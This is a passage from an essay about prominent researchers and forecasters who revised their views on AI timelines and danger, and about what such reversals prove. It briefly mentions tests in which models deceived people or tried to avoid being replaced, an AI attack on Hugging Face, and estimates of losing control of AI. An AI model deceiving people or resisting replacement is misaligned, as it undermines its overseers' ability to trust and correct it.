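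It is harder to stop forecasters from leaving out subjects on which they would do badly, as Marcus did with revenue and mathematics. To prevent this, they would have to answer some questions written by other people. The survey Cotra used has a new edition each year and is open to anyone, so Marcus and Brooks could fill it in alongside their own lists.

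## Researchers who changed their minds about AI risk, and why

Marcus and Brooks have admitted mistakes on their lists without changing their basic views. A few well-known researchers have changed theirs, and people who worry about AI often cite them as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on why the researchers changed their minds. Some were surprised by what a model could do, and some encountered a new argument. Others might react to an AI's bad behavior or feel responsible for helping to build the technology. It also matters whether they changed their minds about when powerful AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

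### Yudkowsky's turn

Yudkowsky's reversal was the earliest of these, and it was not a response to any real AI system. In 2000, when he co-founded an institute to build a superintelligence, he thought such a mind would be safe because it would be intelligent enough to work out what was right and would do it. By 2003 he thought a superintelligence could easily destroy humanity unless its builders had given it the right goals.

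He explained the change in a series of posts in 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that he had stopped picturing an AI as a kind of person and started picturing it as an optimization process, which steers the world toward some target. Natural selection, for example, produced eyes and wings with no moral aim, and a machine might be just as powerful and also lack one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described realizing that he could have destroyed the world himself and that nothing in nature would have stopped him.

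An argument changed Yudkowsky's mind about how dangerous AI would be, not about when it would arrive. Anyone can examine that argument directly, so the fact that it persuaded him adds little support for it. His change of mind is better evidence that he was sincere, since he gave up the plan on which he had founded his institute.

### Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio in 2023

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was still making fun of language models in June 2022. In an essay for The Economist, he described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time and getting the answer October 2016.

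A year later he was frightened. In an interview that Planned Obsolescence quotes, he said he had expected it to be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind" appeared. Then machines got better at translating, answering hard questions and even writing poetry. He said the progress had "completely caught me off guard" and compared his feeling to terror of an oncoming tsunami. He mostly feared that AI would eclipse humanity. He thought it conceivable, but not clear, that AI would destroy us.

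The journalist Robert Wright documented Geoffrey Hinton's earlier view in a 1983 interview. At the time, most researchers tried to make machines reason by manipulating symbols, and Hinton was an enthusiastic outsider who wanted to build neural networks instead. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) doubts that even Hinton saw then how far neural networks could go.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He had changed his mind partly because the latest models surprised him and partly because of how they compared with the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he guessed that the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more than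 any one person. For decades he had assumed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain, but he now concluded that the machines might have a better way of learning. Identical copies of a model can also share what each one learns, which people can't do.

Hinton also told the newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work, though he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

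Yoshua Bengio had long known the arguments that AI could be dangerous, but they had seemed to concern a distant future. In July 2023 he told a Senate hearing that he "and many others have been surprised by the giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT. The next month he wrote on his website that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but was now 90% confident it would take 5 to 20 years. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

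Bengio was right that many others were surprised. In mid-2022 AI Impacts asked experts when AI would reach milestones such as writing a high school history essay or answering easily googled factual questions better than an expert. The experts expected these to take years. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. Experts surveyed in 2016 had done reasonably well overall, but language was already advancing faster than they expected, while robotics and game playing advanced more slowly.

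None of the three men needed to see an AI misbehave before changing his mind. Bengio has since cited tests in which models deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced. The best-known of these tests came after he had changed his mind, so they may have strengthened his view but can't have caused the change.

### Aaronson on being wrong

In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but had no idea how long it would take. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent" and that it might take thousands of years. When people on Twitter mocked him for this in late 2023, he agreed in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong.

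Aaronson partly defended his earlier view. He argued that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and nobody did. Hardly any experts foresaw what larger neural networks would do, and Aaronson still knew of no principle that would have let him predict it. In 2014 he had wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, but he assumed the experts had a good reason. He changed his mind quickly when he saw the evidence sometime during the pandemic, and he later took a temporary job at OpenAI to work on AI safety.

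He thinks he went wrong by demanding proof only from people who predicted a dramatic change, and not from people who predicted none. He had treated his ignorance as a reason to carry on as if AI were far away. Someone in 2009 who was uncertain about the exponent, and spread their belief evenly over the powers of ten between one year and 10,000 years, would have given AI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance of arriving within a hundred. Someone with those estimates should already have been preparing for AI, which supports his diagnosis.

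Aaronson changed his mind much less about the danger. He once gave a 2% chance to the classic scenario in which a superintelligence with an odd goal kills everyone. He jokingly explained that his worried friends would consider about 50% sane and his other friends about 0.1%, so he took the geometric mean, which is about 2.2%. He gave a much higher chance to a catastrophe in which AI plays some part, because he expects AI to be involved in nearly everything.

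Several experts replied that they hadn't foreseen the boom either. The machine learning theorist Misha Belkin wrote that the theory of 2010 had suggested such progress was impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future. Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author, hadn't seen it coming even in 2019, but he still put the chance of an AI-driven apocalypse in the next 200 years below 1%. The physicist Mark Srednicki thought Aaronson's 2009 view was still correct. He said he would be impressed when an AI found the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from the basic facts, and he noted that ChatGPT couldn't yet multiply.

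### The revisions of 2026

Dwarkesh Patel was probably the most prominent doubter of fast timelines to change his mind in 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he was one of the main people arguing, for a year and a half, that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. Early in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

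The year's results in mathematics changed Patel's mind. AI had solved famous problems without being able to ask deep questions or invent new fields, and he thinks those gaps matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, while an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, so it could benefit greatly from a machine that tries one idea after another. He also cites company figures, including Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The comparison's weak point is that a computer can check a proof with little computation, but finding out whether a training method works on a large model may take a great deal.

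Christiano changed his mind almost entirely about timing. He told Patel that the danger had gone from a hypothetical future one to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". He puts the chance of losing control of AI within a year at significantly more than 10% if developers move at full speed. He wants work on better algorithms to pause until security and alignment catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

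The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). Sentinel looks for early signs of global catastrophes. Its software sorts through millions of news items a week, and its forecasters estimate probabilities for the most worrying developments. The group has a professional reason to take alarming news seriously, but it also routinely quantifies its judgments. Its three-year revision is modest compared with Hofstadter's.

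The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecast that month. According to FutureSearch, three of the forecasters behind "AI 2027" had drifted toward later dates during 2025. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved toward earlier dates again in early 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project attributed this to METR's revised measurements, a faster trend in new models and Kokotajlo's admiration for one of them, Claude Opus 4.6.

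Most of these November revisions followed METR's report on research speed at Anthropic. In a passage quoted in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026), Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and much bigger than the attack on Hugging Face, which was the year's most famous case of misbehavior.

Mowshowitz was less impressed by the people who changed their minds. He thought many of them were revising their forecasts months late, and asked whether they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. His complaint has a sound basis, because someone who can predict that next month's evidence will probably shorten their forecast should shorten it now.

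The programmer Fernando Borretti changed his mind about the danger of AI in 2026, largely because of new arguments. He had been excited about AI. He reasoned that machines had taken over 99% of the jobs people did in 1790 and left everyone richer, and that if no jobs remained this time, he could live happily on a government income. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) explains that he then began to think about politics and saw a danger that doesn't require an AI to disobey anyone. Factory workers and truck drivers can resist a government by refusing to work. If people have no labor to withhold, and machines also fight the wars, he sees no reason why a state would keep paying them an income or stop short of any degree of repression.

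### Moves toward less concern

Few well-known people who once feared an AI catastrophe no longer do. Most apparent cases are changes of mind about something narrower.

In 2025, the "AI 2027" forecasters moved their predicted dates later, which attracted attention. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated the later dates as confirmation of his criticism and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. But the forecasters had changed their minds about timing, and within months they partly reversed that change.

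In August 2026 Sam Altman said he had been wrong about how soon AI would disrupt the economy, because businesses were adopting it more slowly than he had expected. *Sam Altman Admits He Was 'Wrong' About AI* (Puri, 2026) also reports his view that the industry had made AI seem scary, though he has an obvious interest in making it seem less so. He evidently still worried about superintelligence, since he proposed limits on it three months later.

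Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic because of his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to design an AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. He still thought the problem was real, but he had found a possible solution. Nobody has yet built an AI of this kind at the level of the leading models.

The AI researcher Alex Turner came to doubt an argument he had helped to make. He was the lead author of a 2021 paper proving that, in many simple environments, the best strategy for most goals involves keeping options open, which the paper treated as a kind of power. Turner later wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting it, because readers might take a theorem about perfect strategies as a forecast of what trained systems will do. This reasoning moved him toward less concern, but it removes only one of the reasons for worry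 about AI.

Litt's early concession to Besiroglu is the other clear reversal of 2026 among people who doubt language models. Neither Marcus nor LeCun gave up his main doubts that year.

### Timing and danger

| Who | When | Mainly about | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2000–2003 | Danger | New argument |
| Aaronson | During the pandemic | Timing | Surprise |
| Hofstadter | 2022–2023 | Timing, then danger | Surprise |
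| Hinton | 2023 | Both | Surprise and a new argument |
| Bengio | 2023 | Timing, then danger | Surprise |
| Borretti | By September 2026 | Danger | New arguments |
| Patel | Fall 2026 | Timing | Surprise and a new argument |
| Christiano | Fall 2026 | Timing | Faster AI research |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Timing | Faster AI research |

Expecting advanced AI sooner can make somebody much more worried without changing what they think it will do. Suppose Ines always believed that a superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, but didn't expect one for 300 years. If she now expects it in ten, she has good reason to be alarmed, even though she still puts the chance at 20%. Events have confirmed only her change of mind about timing. Bengio changed his mind largely in this way, so ChatGPT's success supports his new timeline much more than it supports his fears.

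No one on the list changed their mind mainly because an AI misbehaved. The last column also leaves out a sense of responsibility. Feeling responsible helps explain why Hinton and Bengio spoke out so forcefully, but it isn't a reason to think AI is dangerous, since people can feel responsible for something that turns out to be harmless.

### What a reversal proves

A large reversal is good evidence that the person's old view was badly wrong. Suppose someone gives each of many events a 1% chance. If her probabilities are accurate, about 1% of those events will happen. Half of the events she later raises to 50% should happen, so she should raise at most one in 50 of them that far. Someone who makes such a jump has either seen very unusual evidence or started with a number that was too low.

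The same reasoning does not support Hofstadter's new view. In 1979 he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing except play chess. He had overestimated what success at chess would mean, and in 2022 he underestimated how much AI was about to improve. Neither mistake shows that he can now judge how an AI more intelligent than people would behave.

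The number of reversals is also a poor guide to how opinion is changing, because some get much more publicity than others. If 20 researchers become more worried and 20 become less worried, but newspapers cover 15 of the first group and two of the second, readers will think opinion is moving strongly in one direction. A famous researcher who regrets his life's work makes a better news story than a professor who has become slightly less worried. Surveys that ask the same people twice avoid this problem. In the 2022 tournament, for example, hardly anyone changed their mind about the risk.

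The reversals are also not independent of each other, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio were all reacting to the same few language models, and most of the forecasters who moved in November 2026 had read the same report. If METR's estimate is too high, those forecasters are probably all wrong.

LeCun worked with Hinton as a young researcher, shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, and saw the same systems they did, but he did not change his mind. He thinks language models lack what a machine would need to be dangerous, so their fluency did not alarm him. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". That month he also argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto, alongside Melanie Mitchell, a former doctoral student of Hofstadter's who also remained unconvinced.

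LeCun has also argued that researchers understand their models too well to face any large, dangerous surprises. Wright replies that recent AI has been full of surprises. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 correctly answered 40% of questions about what other people know or believe, and GPT-4 95%, although nobody had set out to teach them this. Kosinski's published paper, which used stricter tests, lowered GPT-4's score to 75%, but that is still surprising. Wright's reply is a good answer to LeCun's claim about understanding but a weaker one to his claim about danger, because an unexpected ability need not be harmful.

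Neither Hinton's reversal nor LeCun's steadiness proves who is right. LeCun may have been right all along, or he may be slow to notice that he is wrong, and his company depends on language models reaching a limit. Experts could draw either conclusion from the models of 2023, and they could still disagree about the evidence in November 2026. Ege Erdil knew about the evidence that had changed Patel's view but still put his median date for full automation at 2040, according to Patel's summary of his debate with Kokotajlo. The two debaters also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that today's are mostly nice.

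Changes of mind would be more informative if people said beforehand what would cause them. Before Christiano lost the Olympiad bet, he wrote down how far a loss might shift his probabilities. Anyone could then check whether he updated as much as he had said he might, instead of trusting his later account of what persuaded him.
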